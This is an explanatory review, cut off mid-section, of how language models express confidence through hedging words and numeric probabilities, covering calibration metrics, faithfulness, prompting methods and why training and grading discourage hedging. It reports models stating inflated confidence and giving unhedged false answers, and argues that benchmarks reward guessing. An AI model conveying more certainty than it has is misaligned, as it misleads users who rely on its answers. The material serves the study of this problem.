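# Hedging words and numeric probabilities as ways for language models to state confidence

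## Two ways to state confidence, and how each is judged

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes its answers one fragment of text at a time. Some of its answers to factual questions are false, and the false ones tend to read as fluently as the true ones. A statement of confidence inside the answer can warn the reader, and it comes in two forms, words and numbers. Take the question of who wrote the screenplay for the film *The Dress*. A model might answer in any of these ways:

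- Alex van Warmerdam wrote it.
- Alex van Warmerdam probably wrote it.
- I'm not sure, but I think Alex van Warmerdam wrote it.
- Alex van Warmerdam wrote it (confidence: 70%).

"Probably" and "I'm not sure, but I think" are hedges, words or phrases that mark how sure the speaker is. The 70% is numeric confidence, a probability or a score from 0 to 100 that the model writes as text about its own answer. The flat version contains neither, and most readers will take it as close to certain. To compare the two forms, researchers first have to translate the hedges into a number, which is called the answer's linguistic confidence.

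Linguists often use "hedge" only for wording that weakens a claim. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) contrast these hedges with strengtheners such as "I am sure that", and call both epistemic markers. The contrast matters little for measuring confidence, since "almost certainly" and "possibly" are points on one scale.

The phrase "verbalized confidence" is even more misleading, because it can refer to numbers or words. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) points out that Lin and colleagues used it in 2022 for both "61%" and "medium confidence". Ulmer and colleagues also use "verbalized uncertainty" for both forms, and found that most of the work they surveyed under that heading used only numbers. By contrast, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language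 Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes numerical from linguistic verbal uncertainty, as does *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026). Even "linguistic" is ambiguous, since *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives "I am 90% sure" as an example of linguistic uncertainty. A claim that verbalized confidence works well or badly is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the models wrote numbers or words.

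Numeric probabilities are also less exact than they look. Ulmer and colleagues note that people treat multiples of five as round numbers, so "70%" usually means about 70%, while "52%" implies precision. A model that gives a number can suggest more precision than its estimate has.

### The answer, the speaker, and no answer at all

A hedge can describe the answer, as "probably" does, or the speaker, as "I'm not sure" does. Juanchich, Gourdon-Kanhukamwe and Sirota (2017), in *"I am uncertain" vs "It is uncertain"*, link this difference in wording to whether people see uncertainty as external, coming from the world, or internal, coming from a lack of knowledge. A speaker's choice of "it" or "I" can signal which kind they mean.

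For language models, the closest parallel is the difference between an unclear question and missing knowledge. The 2024 paper by Yona and colleagues gives an example of each. A model asked when the first Harry Potter film came out can reply that the date is 4 November 2001 if the user means the global premiere. A model asked when an airline first served a meal in flight can reply, "I'm not sure, but I think it was in 1908." (Uncertainty from ambiguity or noise in the data is usually called aleatoric, and uncertainty from missing knowledge is usually called epistemic. The paper swaps the terms.) A bare 70% would fit both cases, however accurate it was, but words can show that the first user should rephrase the question and the second should look up the answer.

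An abstention, such as "I don't know", differs from both kinds of hedge because it makes no claim that can be graded. "I'm not sure" is an abstention on its own but becomes part of a hedge when an answer follows, as in "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1908". Experimenters usually drop abstentions before computing scores. In the 2024 experiments of Yona and colleagues, models abstained on 1% of questions under a plain prompt and on 10% under a prompt that asked them to hedge when uncertain, so the two prompts were graded on somewhat different sets of answers. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) observe in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* that abstaining also leaves the reader with no candidate answers and no idea of their likelihood.

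### Matching accuracy

Researchers judge confidence statements by three standards. The oldest compares the statements with the facts, and it covers calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct at that confidence, so 70% of the answers given at 70% should be right. Discrimination is how well the confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Both are properties of a set of answers, since a single answer given at 70% can be right or wrong without showing that the 70% was a mistake.

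The common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the N answers into bins B₁ to B_M by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ)|

Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. With N₊ correct answers, N₋ wrong ones, and c for the confidence of each:

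AUROC = (1 / (N₊ × N₋)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ s(cᵢ, cⱼ)

Here i runs over the correct answers and j over the wrong ones, and s is 1 if cᵢ > cⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 if cᵢ < cⱼ. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It puts 90% on 60 of the answers, and 45 of those are right, an accuracy of 75%. It puts 60% on the other 40, and 24 of those are right, which is exactly 60%. The first group is off by 0.15 and the second by nothing, so

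ECE = 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09

AUROC compares each of the 69 correct answers with each of the 31 wrong ones, giving 2,139 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence (90% against 60%) in 720 pairs, the two are tied in 1,059, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 360. Counting ties as half gives (720 + 529.5) / 2,139, or about 0.58. The model's stated confidence is fairly close to its actual accuracy on average, but it separates correct answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance.

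Small changes to the example show how independent ECE and AUROC are. If the model wrote 75% wherever it now writes 90%, ECE would fall to 0, but AUROC would stay at 0.58 because it depends only on the order of the scores. If the model wrote 69% on every answer, ECE would again be 0 and AUROC would drop to 0.5. Yona and colleagues (2026) make the same point with a model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 0.6.

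*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) prints a version of the AUROC formula that gives no credit for ties. On the 100 answers above, it would give 0.34, which looks worse than guessing. The difference from the standard formula disappears when scores are finely graded, but not with hedges, since a model that rotates among four phrases produces at most four distinct scores under a fixed table. ECE ignores the direction of the error, so a model that is 15 points overconfident gets the same score as one that is 15 points underconfident.

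How much discrimination a model needs depends on how its confidence is used. In 2026 Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that errs on 25% of questions and has an AUROC of 0.71. It would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers to cut its error rate to 5% by withholding the least confident ones. At an AUROC of 0.85 the loss is still around 28%, and it becomes negligible only from about 0.95 upwards. The values they collected from earlier studies of factual question answering mostly lay between 0.70 and 0.85. They therefore argue for hedging over abstaining. If a calibrated model withholds every answer in which it has 60% confidence, it loses six correct answers for every four errors it avoids, whereas hedging lets the reader see all ten answers with a warning.

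### Matching the model's own certainty

The second standard, faithfulness, compares the statement with the model instead of the world. It asks whether the confidence that an answer conveys matches the model's intrinsic confidence, an estimate of its certainty taken from its behaviour. The 2024 paper by Yona and colleagues defines the score for an answer with a single claim as

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − intrinsic confidence|

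and averages the gaps if the answer makes several claims. Decisiveness is how certain the claim sounds, from 0 to 1: the probability that someone would give it judging only from the response. If a model asserts something flatly (decisiveness 1) with an intrinsic confidence of 0.6, the score is 0.6. Unlike ECE, this score exists for every single answer.

There are two main ways to estimate intrinsic confidence. One reads the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, the words or word fragments it could write next. On multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues took the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescaled them to sum to one; on short-answer questions they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability of "true". For a longer answer of n tokens, Tao and colleagues take the n-th root of the probability of the whole text,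 so that length alone does not make an answer look doubtful. But many commercial models sit behind interfaces that withhold token probabilities. The other way is repeated sampling, which needs only the text. One asks the same question k more times and counts how often the new answers contradict the original:

intrinsic confidence = 1 − (number of contradicting answers / k)

Yona and colleagues use k = 20, so six contradictions give a score of 0.70. A second model compares the answers and counts "Honolulu" and "Hawaii" as agreeing, which a measure based on exact wording would miss. In one of their examples, the answer to the *Dress* question was "Harold Pinter" under a plain prompt and "probably Alex van Warmerdam" under a prompt that asked for hedges.

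Sampling measures how stable an answer is, and the true-or-false question measures the model's assessment of an answer it has already given. Both are indirect measures of belief and they can disagree, so a finding about faithfulness depends partly on the chosen estimator. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) chose sampling in *MetaFaith* after the other estimators they tried aligned poorly with decisiveness. Sampling also takes a lot of computation, and Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, treat it as an offline diagnostic rather than something to run with every reply. According to *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), existing evaluations of faithfulness cannot handle long chains of reasoning.

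A model that never hedges has an average faithfulness score equal to its average intrinsic confidence, so it can look faithful if that confidence is usually high. To prevent this, Yona and colleagues sort answers into ten bins by intrinsic confidence and weight the bins equally, a measure they call conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). A model that never hedges then scores 0.5, which they treat as the baseline. That baseline is too low, because a model that conveyed exactly 50% confidence on every answer would score 0.75, above the best result in their experiments (0.70), without indicating which answers to doubt.

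Although users care about the truth, Yona and colleagues argue for judging a model's stated confidence against its own certainty. They reason that calibration which is also informative requires a model to identify which of its claims are false, and that models are worst at this on the questions where a warning matters most. Faithfulness requires only that a model report something already present in it. This standard therefore doesn't penalize confident errors, which Yona and colleagues (2026) call "honest mistakes" and leave to be fixed by improving the model's knowledge. Progress on one standard also doesn't bring progress on the other. For each of 16 models, Liu and colleagues correlated cMFG with the ECE of intrinsic confidence across datasets and prompts. The correlations ran from −0.31 to 0.58, and for nine of the models they lay within 0.25 of zero. The larger ones were mostly positive,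 so greater faithfulness tended to go with worse calibration.

### Leaving the reader with the right belief

A statement can match both the facts and the model and still mislead a reader who misinterprets it. Band and colleagues define calibration through the reader. Someone reads a model's text, later meets a question that the text bears on, and forms a probability for each possible answer. The model is calibrated for that reader if those probabilities are calibrated. Their example is a doctor who reads a clinical note written by a model, forecasts the diagnosis and picks a treatment. Calibrated forecasts let the doctor estimate correctly how bad the result of each treatment is likely to be. Real consequences are hard to trace back to a text, so Band and colleagues score the forecast by the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the correct answer. A reader who gave it 0.8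 scores −0.22, and one who gave it 0.2 scores −1.61.

Steyvers and colleagues compare the model's internal confidence in its answers with the reader's confidence in them. Their calibration gap is the difference in how well the two track accuracy, and their discrimination gap is the difference in AUROC. In their toy example, the model's probability for its chosen option is 0.46, while a user who has read its explanation puts the chance that the answer is right at 0.95.

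The standards differ most clearly in a thought experiment from the 2024 paper by Yona and colleagues, in which a model has learned from conspiracy channels and is very sure of some falsehoods. To add numbers, suppose the model gives 100 such answers, its intrinsic confidence in each is 0.95, and 30 are right. If it writes "95%" each time, it is perfectly faithful and its ECE is 0.65. If it writes "30%", its ECE is 0 and its faithfulness is 0.35. People read hedges differently, so if it writes "possibly" instead, a reader who takes that as 30% ends up with calibrated beliefs and one who takes it as 60% does not. A reader who has learned to discount this model's "95%" to 30% also ends up with calibrated beliefs, even though that number is badly wrong at face value.

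## How models produce a confidence number

Researchers request a confidence number in the prompt, the model generates it as text in the same way as the rest of its reply, and a short program then extracts the digits. Choices at each step change the number that researchers score.

### From the request to the score

In most experiments, the model gives its answer and the number in response to one prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) use wording from Tian and colleagues (2023) to ask for a "best guess" and the probability, between 0 and 1, that it is correct. The model must write only the guess, after the label "Guess:", and the probability, after "Probability:". Because the model writes the guess first, the probability can depend on the guess, but not the reverse.

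Other prompts change what comes before the number. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, compared five:

- The plain prompt asks for an answer and a confidence.
- A chain-of-thought prompt asks the model to reason step by step first.
- A multi-step prompt asks for a confidence in each step of the reasoning, and the experimenter multiplies them. Five steps at 95% each give 77%.
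- A top-k prompt asks for the k best guesses, each with its own probability.
- Self-probing opens a new chat, shows the model the question with a possible answer, and asks how likely that answer is to be correct.

Wang and Zhang describe an extension of the top-k prompt in which the probabilities must sum to 1 and one of the options is "None of the above". A model might give Paris 0.62, London 0.18, Berlin 0.05 and "None of the above" 0.15. This makes it harder for the model to put 95% on its first answer, because the other options must also get a share of the total.

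Many models write 95 as two tokens, a 9 and then a 5. At each position the model assigns a probability to every digit, but the reply shows only the digit it picked. A model that gave 8 and 9 nearly equal probabilities for the first digit can print the same "95%" as one that gave 9 a much higher probability.

A pattern-matching rule then extracts the number. Kim and Kang's rule takes the number after "Probability:" or, if the label is missing, the first standalone number between 0 and 1. They needed this fallback for 331 of 19,604 replies, mostly because one model tended to put the probability in bold type and another sometimes left out the labels. They dropped replies with no usable answer or number. The highest loss was 10% of replies on one dataset, from a small model called Ministral-3-8B, whose long answers often hit the length limit before it reached the probability. When Kim and Kang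 switched to a scale of 0 to 100 and required the label, they could keep only 26% of the replies from Llama-3-8B. Calibration scores from such a run cover only the replies that followed the format, which may not be typical.

### High, round numbers

Xiong and colleagues found in 2023 that models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and that their accuracy was much lower than their stated confidence. Over eight datasets, the average expected calibration error (ECE) under the plain prompt fell from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4, but AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, rose only from 0.51 to 0.63. On one set of school maths problems, GPT-4 reasoned step by step, answered 93.6% correctly and gave 100% confidence for every answer. Its ECE was therefore a near-ideal 0.064, even though its stated confidence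 could not be used to identify the wrong answers.

Newer models' confidence numbers cluster in the same way. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to state their confidence as an integer from 0 to 100 on questions about general knowledge, school maths and common misconceptions. Of the six, only Gemini 3.1 Pro was released in 2026.

| Model | Most frequent value (share of answers) | Share of the top three values | Distinct values used | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
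|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42%) | 85% | 21 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.88 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 (36%) | 78% | 28 | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51%) | 89% | 19 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.82 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 (39%) | 82% | 24 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68%) | 92% | 17 | 0.78 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (56%) | 90% | 15 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is mostly lower than in 2023, though the questions differ. Overconfidence remains. When GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of 95, it was right 85% of the time, and when Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100, it was right 79% of the time.

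The AUROC column is harder to trust. If Gemini 3.1 Pro gives a confidence of 100 on 68% of its answers and 21% of those are wrong, then about two thirds of all its errors have a confidence of 100. If all the answers were pooled, AUROC could then be at most about 0.6, however well the model ranked the rest, but the table lists 0.79. Dai and Wang average each figure over three datasets, which could explain part of the gap.

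Part of the clustering seems to come from models favouring certain number tokens. When Dai and Wang raised the scale's minimum from 0 to 60, the scores stayed near the top instead of spreading over the new range. On odd ranges such as 0 to 73, the models still favoured round numbers. Xiong and colleagues suggest that models imitate the way people talk about confidence.

### Ties, and a way to break them

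A model that uses only a few confidence values gives many answers the same score. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B label 872 film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence in each label. The model used eight different values and wrote 95% for more than half of the reviews.

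Suppose someone wants to keep only the labels above some confidence threshold and send the rest to a person. One threshold rejects 23.6% of the labels and leaves the others 97.9% accurate. The next higher threshold rejects 39.7% and leaves the others 98.7% accurate. No threshold falls between these two, so reaching 98% accuracy means sending another 16% of all the labels to a person.

Ties can also distort comparisons between methods. A common score is the area under a curve that plots accuracy on the kept answers against the share rejected. By convention, the curve ends at 100% accuracy when every answer has been rejected. Many researchers join the points with straight lines, so the last line rises steadily to 100% across a method's top group of tied answers, even though no threshold can separate right from wrong within that group. This inflates the score, and larger groups inflate it more.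 When Merdjanovska and colleagues replaced the lines with steps, the score for plain written confidence, averaged over four datasets, fell from 0.758 to 0.713. A method that measures agreement among four sampled answers, which produces even fewer distinct values, dropped from first of five methods (0.808) to last (0.683).

Their remedy uses the digit probabilities that the printed number leaves out. Instead of taking the digits at face value, it computes the expected value at each position:

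confidence = Σ_d 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ_d d × P(units digit = d)

Each sum runs over the digits 0 to 9. Suppose a model prints 95, with probabilities of 0.7 for 9 and 0.3 for 8 as the tens digit, and 0.8 for 5 and 0.2 for 0 as the units digit. The tens contribute 63 + 24 = 87 and the units contribute 4, so the confidence is 91. The formula treats the two digits as independent, but they are not, because the units probabilities were computed after a 9 and might have been different after an 8. Merdjanovska and colleagues accept the approximation because the tens digit contributes most of the result.

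On the film reviews, this increased the number of distinct values from eight to 630, and meeting the 98% target now required rejecting only 28.1% of the labels. Over the four datasets, the area under the stepped curve rose from 0.713 to 0.736. The gain is almost entirely in resolution, since AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670 and ECE fell only from 0.235 to 0.234. The method needs access to token probabilities. Averaging the written numbers from four sampled replies does almost as well (0.734) but takes four times as many tokens.

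### Sensitivity to the prompt, the scale and the scoring

Xiong and colleagues found no prompt that worked best in every case. Self-probing gave the most consistent gains for GPT-4, and the top-k prompt did best for GPT-3.5. Asking for two guesses still helps somewhat with later models. In experiments by Merdjanovska and colleagues, it lowered the ECE of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 0.184 to 0.131. A lower ECE doesn't always mean that the stated confidence improved. Step-by-step prompts often reduced ECE in 2023 because the answers got better while the stated confidence stayed between 80% and 100%.

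The choice of scale matters less. Dai and Wang compared five scales, from 0–5 to 0–100, by metacognitive efficiency, a ratio in which 1 means that the confidence captures all the available information about which answers are right. All seven models did better on 0–20 than on 0–100, but the gains were modest: from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2, and from 0.74 to 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A step on the 0–20 scale equals five percentage points, which is roughly the resolution that models use on the 0–100 scale anyway. Merdjanovska and colleagues saw almost no change in usefulness when they moved from 0–100 to 0–9, where the ratings clustered at 8 and 9.

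The grading rule can change how overconfident a model appears, even when its output stays the same. On three of their datasets, Kim and Kang first accepted an answer if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it, and then required an exact match. Average accuracy fell from 49% to 39%. Under the exact-match rule, the written confidence was above accuracy in all 15 combinations of model and dataset, so the drop made the models appear about ten points more overconfident on average.

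Scoring choices matter most when researchers compare the written number with the model's token probabilities. Earlier studies disagree about which is better calibrated. Kim and Kang took five small open models and four datasets, kept every answer and every written number fixed, and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they read its token probability. The average token probability was 0.15 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.73 when it followed the prompt that had produced it. Its AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76, while that of the written number stayed at 0.70, so the written number ranked answers better than the token probability read after the bare question but worse than the one read after the original prompt. The change of text also reversed which of the two had the lower ECE in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. Most of the effect came from the instruction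 to give only a short guess, and the request for a probability added little to the ranking. The effect was much smaller for most of the models when they picked a letter from a list of options. Researchers who compare written confidence with token probabilities therefore need to report the full prompt.

Kim and Kang also tested the written number directly by placing an answer after "Guess:" and letting the model write only the probability. When an answer had more than one correct form, the dataset's main form scored 11 points higher on average than the first alternative on its list. The main form was also much closer to what the models would have written themselves. The models were poor at telling a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. The correct answer scored only 6 points higher, and in 46% of pairs the two got the same number. The models could recognize an answer of the wrong kind,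 and gave answers taken from unrelated questions an average of 18%.

### Why reasoning first helps

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six of them with ordinary models built on the same base. The models chose from ten confidence bins, each with a phrase and a range, such as "Almost certain (0.9–1.0)". The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. Results were similar when the models wrote a plain probability.

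Higher accuracy does not explain this. GLM-Z1, a reasoning model, was 7 points less accurate than its non-reasoning counterpart on one factual question set, yet its ECE was lower (0.209 against 0.246) and its AUROC higher (0.721 against 0.643). The count of 33 may be slightly off because the results tables give identical figures for two models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, which looks like a copying error.

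Yoon and colleagues cut the reasoning short at different points and asked the model for its confidence at each one. In one example, the model's answer is Cleisthenes from the start. Its confidence rises when a supporting fact appears in the reasoning, falls when Pericles comes up as an alternative, and rises again when Pericles is ruled out. Calibration improved steadily as the reasoning went on in reasoning models, but not in ordinary ones. Removing the detours and second thoughts made calibration worse, while telling the model to reason about its own confidence helped only a little.

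Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, varied how much DeepSeek R1-32B reasoned on 270 questions. If the model stopped too early, they appended "Wait," to make it continue. If it ran too long, they cut it off. For comparison, they used semantic entropy, which samples ten short answers, groups them by meaning and measures how spread out they are across the groups. This method used about as many tokens as the 200-token reasoning condition.

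| Method | Facts: accuracy | Facts: AUROC | Maths: accuracy | Maths: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written number, no reasoning | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.59 |
| Written number after about 200 tokens of reasoning | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy, ten short answers | 0.47 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

On factual questions, reasoning hardly changed the answers but made the stated confidence far more informative. In maths, the model needed about 3,500 tokens of reasoning before its written confidence was nearly as informative as semantic entropy. Across all the questions, average confidence in wrong answers fell to about 80%, while confidence in correct answers stayed near 95%.

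Podolak and Verma think that DeepSeek's final confidence number summarizes the alternative answers that came up in its reasoning. To test this, they gave the reasoning alone to a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, which listed the candidate answers and predicted which one DeepSeek would choose. GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty score was higher when its prediction was less certain. With the longest chains of reasoning, this score separated right from wrong answers about as well as DeepSeek's own number did (AUROC of 0.841 against 0.851).

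Their conclusion that the model has no inner sense of certainty until it has written down its alternatives goes further than the evidence. The rank correlation between the reader's scores and DeepSeek's was only 0.57, so the two often disagreed about which answers were doubtful. The reader may also have picked up remarks about confidence as well as the alternatives, since the prompt told DeepSeek to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned, and the sample chain includes the sentence "I'm pretty confident about that." Reasoning adds a good deal of information to a weak signal that is already there. Without reasoning, the written number still reached 0.66 on facts in this study and averaged 0.70 in Kim and Kang's experiments, where the models wrote only a guess and a probability.

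The benefit of reasoning also depends on the task. When Merdjanovska and colleagues switched reasoning on for their classification tasks, AUROC went from 0.661 to 0.659 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.691 to 0.707 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. This may be because deciding whether a film review is positive offers few alternatives to explore. The confidence values also still clustered, with the five most common covering about 90% of the answers.

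### What the digits tell a reader

When the same model is given the same prompt, a higher confidence number usually means the answer is more likely to be correct. This may not hold when comparing different models. In Dai and Wang's results, a 95 from GPT-5.2 was more reliable than a 100 from Gemini 3.1 Pro. To turn either number into a probability, a reader needs to know how often that model was right when it gave that number on similar questions with a similar prompt.

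Small differences between confidence numbers mean very little. Even if a model's 93s and 95s were perfectly calibrated, it would take more than a thousand answers at each value to show reliably that they differed, and models rarely write 93. The weighted formula can turn a printed 95 into 91.3. The extra digit is useful for sorting a large number of answers, but the formula's average calibration error was practically the same as that of the round numbers it replaced.

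## Why models seldom hedge in ordinary answers

Language models state a numeric confidence because a prompt asks for it. People routinely add "probably" or "I think" to their answers without being asked, but language models mostly answer without hedging.

### How often models hedge

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested nine models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families on 284 multiple-choice questions between June and November 2023. They used 49 prompts. In eight they asked for step-by-step reasoning, in 40 they asked the model to express its certainty, and in 16 of those 40 they asked for reasoning as well. In the remaining prompt they asked for neither. They then searched the replies for strengtheners, such as "I'm certain it's", and weakeners, such as "maybe it's".

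Under the plain prompt, 5% of the answers contained a marker of either kind. The share rose to 16% with a prompt to give reasoning and to 65% with a prompt to express certainty. The 5% figure comes from a single prompt in exam format, which encourages single-letter answers, so a conversational question might have produced more hedges.

When the models did mark their confidence, they expressed certainty more often than doubt. Across the other 48 prompts, 20% of the answers had a strengthener and 14% a weakener. Answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and answers with weakeners 32%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. The wording therefore carried some information, but 47% of the answers with strengtheners were wrong. People in Zhou and colleagues' user experiment relied on plain statements about as often as on strengthened ones, so leaving out the strengthener does not remove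 the problem.

All nine models are now old, but later measurements show a similar pattern. In March 2025 the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave chatbots snippets of news articles and asked them for the headline, date and publisher. Ulmer and colleagues report that ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Even if all those hedges were in wrong answers, about 89% of the wrong answers had no hedge.

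*Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Together with the paper's error rates for hedged and unhedged answers, these figures imply that about 17% of all answers contained a hedge and about 44% were wrong. Only 2.1% of the wrong answers used assertive wording, so overconfidence in ordinary answers mostly takes the form of plain false statements rather than phrases like "I'm certain".

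The three hedging rates (5%, 7.5% and about 17%) do not form a trend because the questions, the models and the definitions of a hedge all differ. Hedging also depends on the setting. Ulmer and colleagues put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models in several role-plays. In a neutral setting, most models expressed uncertainty only in words, only in numbers or not at all. When playing a citizen answering a monarch, the models almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. Models can also hedge on request without much guidance. Liu and Cohan found that models told to hedge mostly used about one marker per sentence, even if the prompt did not say how many to use.

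### Training text and human ratings

Developers train a chatbot in stages, and each stage could discourage hedging. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text in the style of the very large collection of documents it was trained on. Instruction tuning then trains it on requests paired with good replies. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of replies. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

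Ulmer and colleagues looked for a cause in the training text. They counted markers in 10,000 examples from each of four public instruction-tuning datasets, and strengtheners outnumbered weakeners in all but Tülu 3. The tilt toward strengtheners is less clear than this suggests, because most markers in every dataset except Aya were neutral or ambiguous. They also ranked common markers by how often they occur in various collections of text and in models' answers. The rankings agreed moderately, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between 0.33 and 0.53.

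This evidence is correlational. Ulmer and colleagues could not tell whether the commercial models had trained on the collections they counted, since the developers do not publish their training data. The dataset counts also compare one kind of marker with another, so they are better evidence about the tilt towards certainty than about why most answers have no marker. Some researchers have taught models to hedge by fine-tuning them on answers with hedges added. This shows that training text can change how much a model hedges, but not that it caused the commercial models to hedge so little.

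Zhou and colleagues place the cause later, in RLHF. Of the three GPT-3 models they compared, the base and instruction-tuned models wrote more weakeners than strengtheners, while the one trained with RLHF wrote more strengtheners. This suggests that pretraining and instruction tuning were not the main source of the tilt toward strengtheners, since it did not appear before RLHF. The Llama 2 chat models also wrote more strengtheners, although their base models wrote more weakeners. But the models compared were finished products that may differ in other ways, and only the GPT-3 comparison separates instruction tuning from RLHF, because the Llama 2 chat models had gone through both.

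Next they tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project on questions of the form "What is the capital of X?", with only an opening such as "I think it's" as the reply. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and weakeners −1.86. This is direct evidence about one reward model, since the experimenters chose the wording and measured the score. However, the replies contained no answer, and a reward model may score a fragment differently from a complete sentence.

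Zhou and colleagues also examined the preference data behind that reward model:

| Marker | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Strengtheners | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Weakeners | 4.47% | 5.02% |

The differences are statistically significant but small. In direct comparisons, raters chose texts with weakeners 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with strengtheners. They also chose texts with strengtheners less often than plain ones, so their preference was more for plain statements than for certainty. That fits the default pattern, in which most answers contain neither type of marker.

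The penalty looks much bigger in the reward model than in the ratings. Developers usually train reward models so that the difference between two scores gives the log-odds that a rater would prefer one text to the other. If that applies here, the gap of 5.89 between plain openings and weakeners means that a rater would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time, but the raters in the data preferred it only slightly. A reward model may turn a mild preference into a strong one, although the odd test replies could account for some of the difference.

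Raters may have rejected hedged replies for being vague or wrong, since a model may hedge most when it knows least. The ratings therefore cannot show whether raters object to the hedges themselves. Testing that requires comparing ratings of the same answer with and without a hedge.

### Graders that mark hedges down

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes an experiment of this kind with both models and people as graders. Researchers often use a language model to grade another model's answers because it costs less than paying people. The experimenters took 2,000 answers that people had already labelled right or wrong and made three versions of each: plain, with a strengthener and with a weakener. Five models then graded every version against a reference answer. For correct answers written by GPT-4, they accepted the following shares:

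| Grading model | Plain | With a strengthener | With a weakener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

The content is the same across each row, so the wording must have caused the change. GPT-4o rejected about one in five of the correct answers that it would have accepted without the weakener. The effect is common, but GPT-4-turbo, an older model, did not show it. The effect was also smaller for correct answers from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, where GPT-4o's acceptance fell only from 88.9% to 82.3%.

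Some weakeners are close to abstentions. One test answer begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then gives a name. Grading this answer as a refusal is a different mistake from marking an answer down for saying "probably", and the averages do not separate the two.

The penalty can reverse a ranking. In another test, Llama-3-70B compared replies from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo and chose GPT-4o's 58.6% of the time. After the experimenters added weakeners to GPT-4o's replies, that share fell to 22.8%.

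Human annotators graded differently. Nine of them, three for each version, judged 100 of the answers against the reference, and their accuracy was 87.3% for plain and strengthened answers and 87.0% for weakened ones. This does not necessarily contradict Zhou and colleagues' claim that raters are biased against uncertainty, because the tasks differ. Graders who can see the right answer only have to check for a match, while raters who choose between two replies without a reference may take a hedge as a sign that a reply is less likely to be true, or less helpful. The experiment shows that people can ignore hedges when they know the answer, but the people whose ratings train reward models usually don't know it.

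Benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare their models, could have a similar effect even with perfect graders. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that most benchmarks reward guessing. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of

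p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

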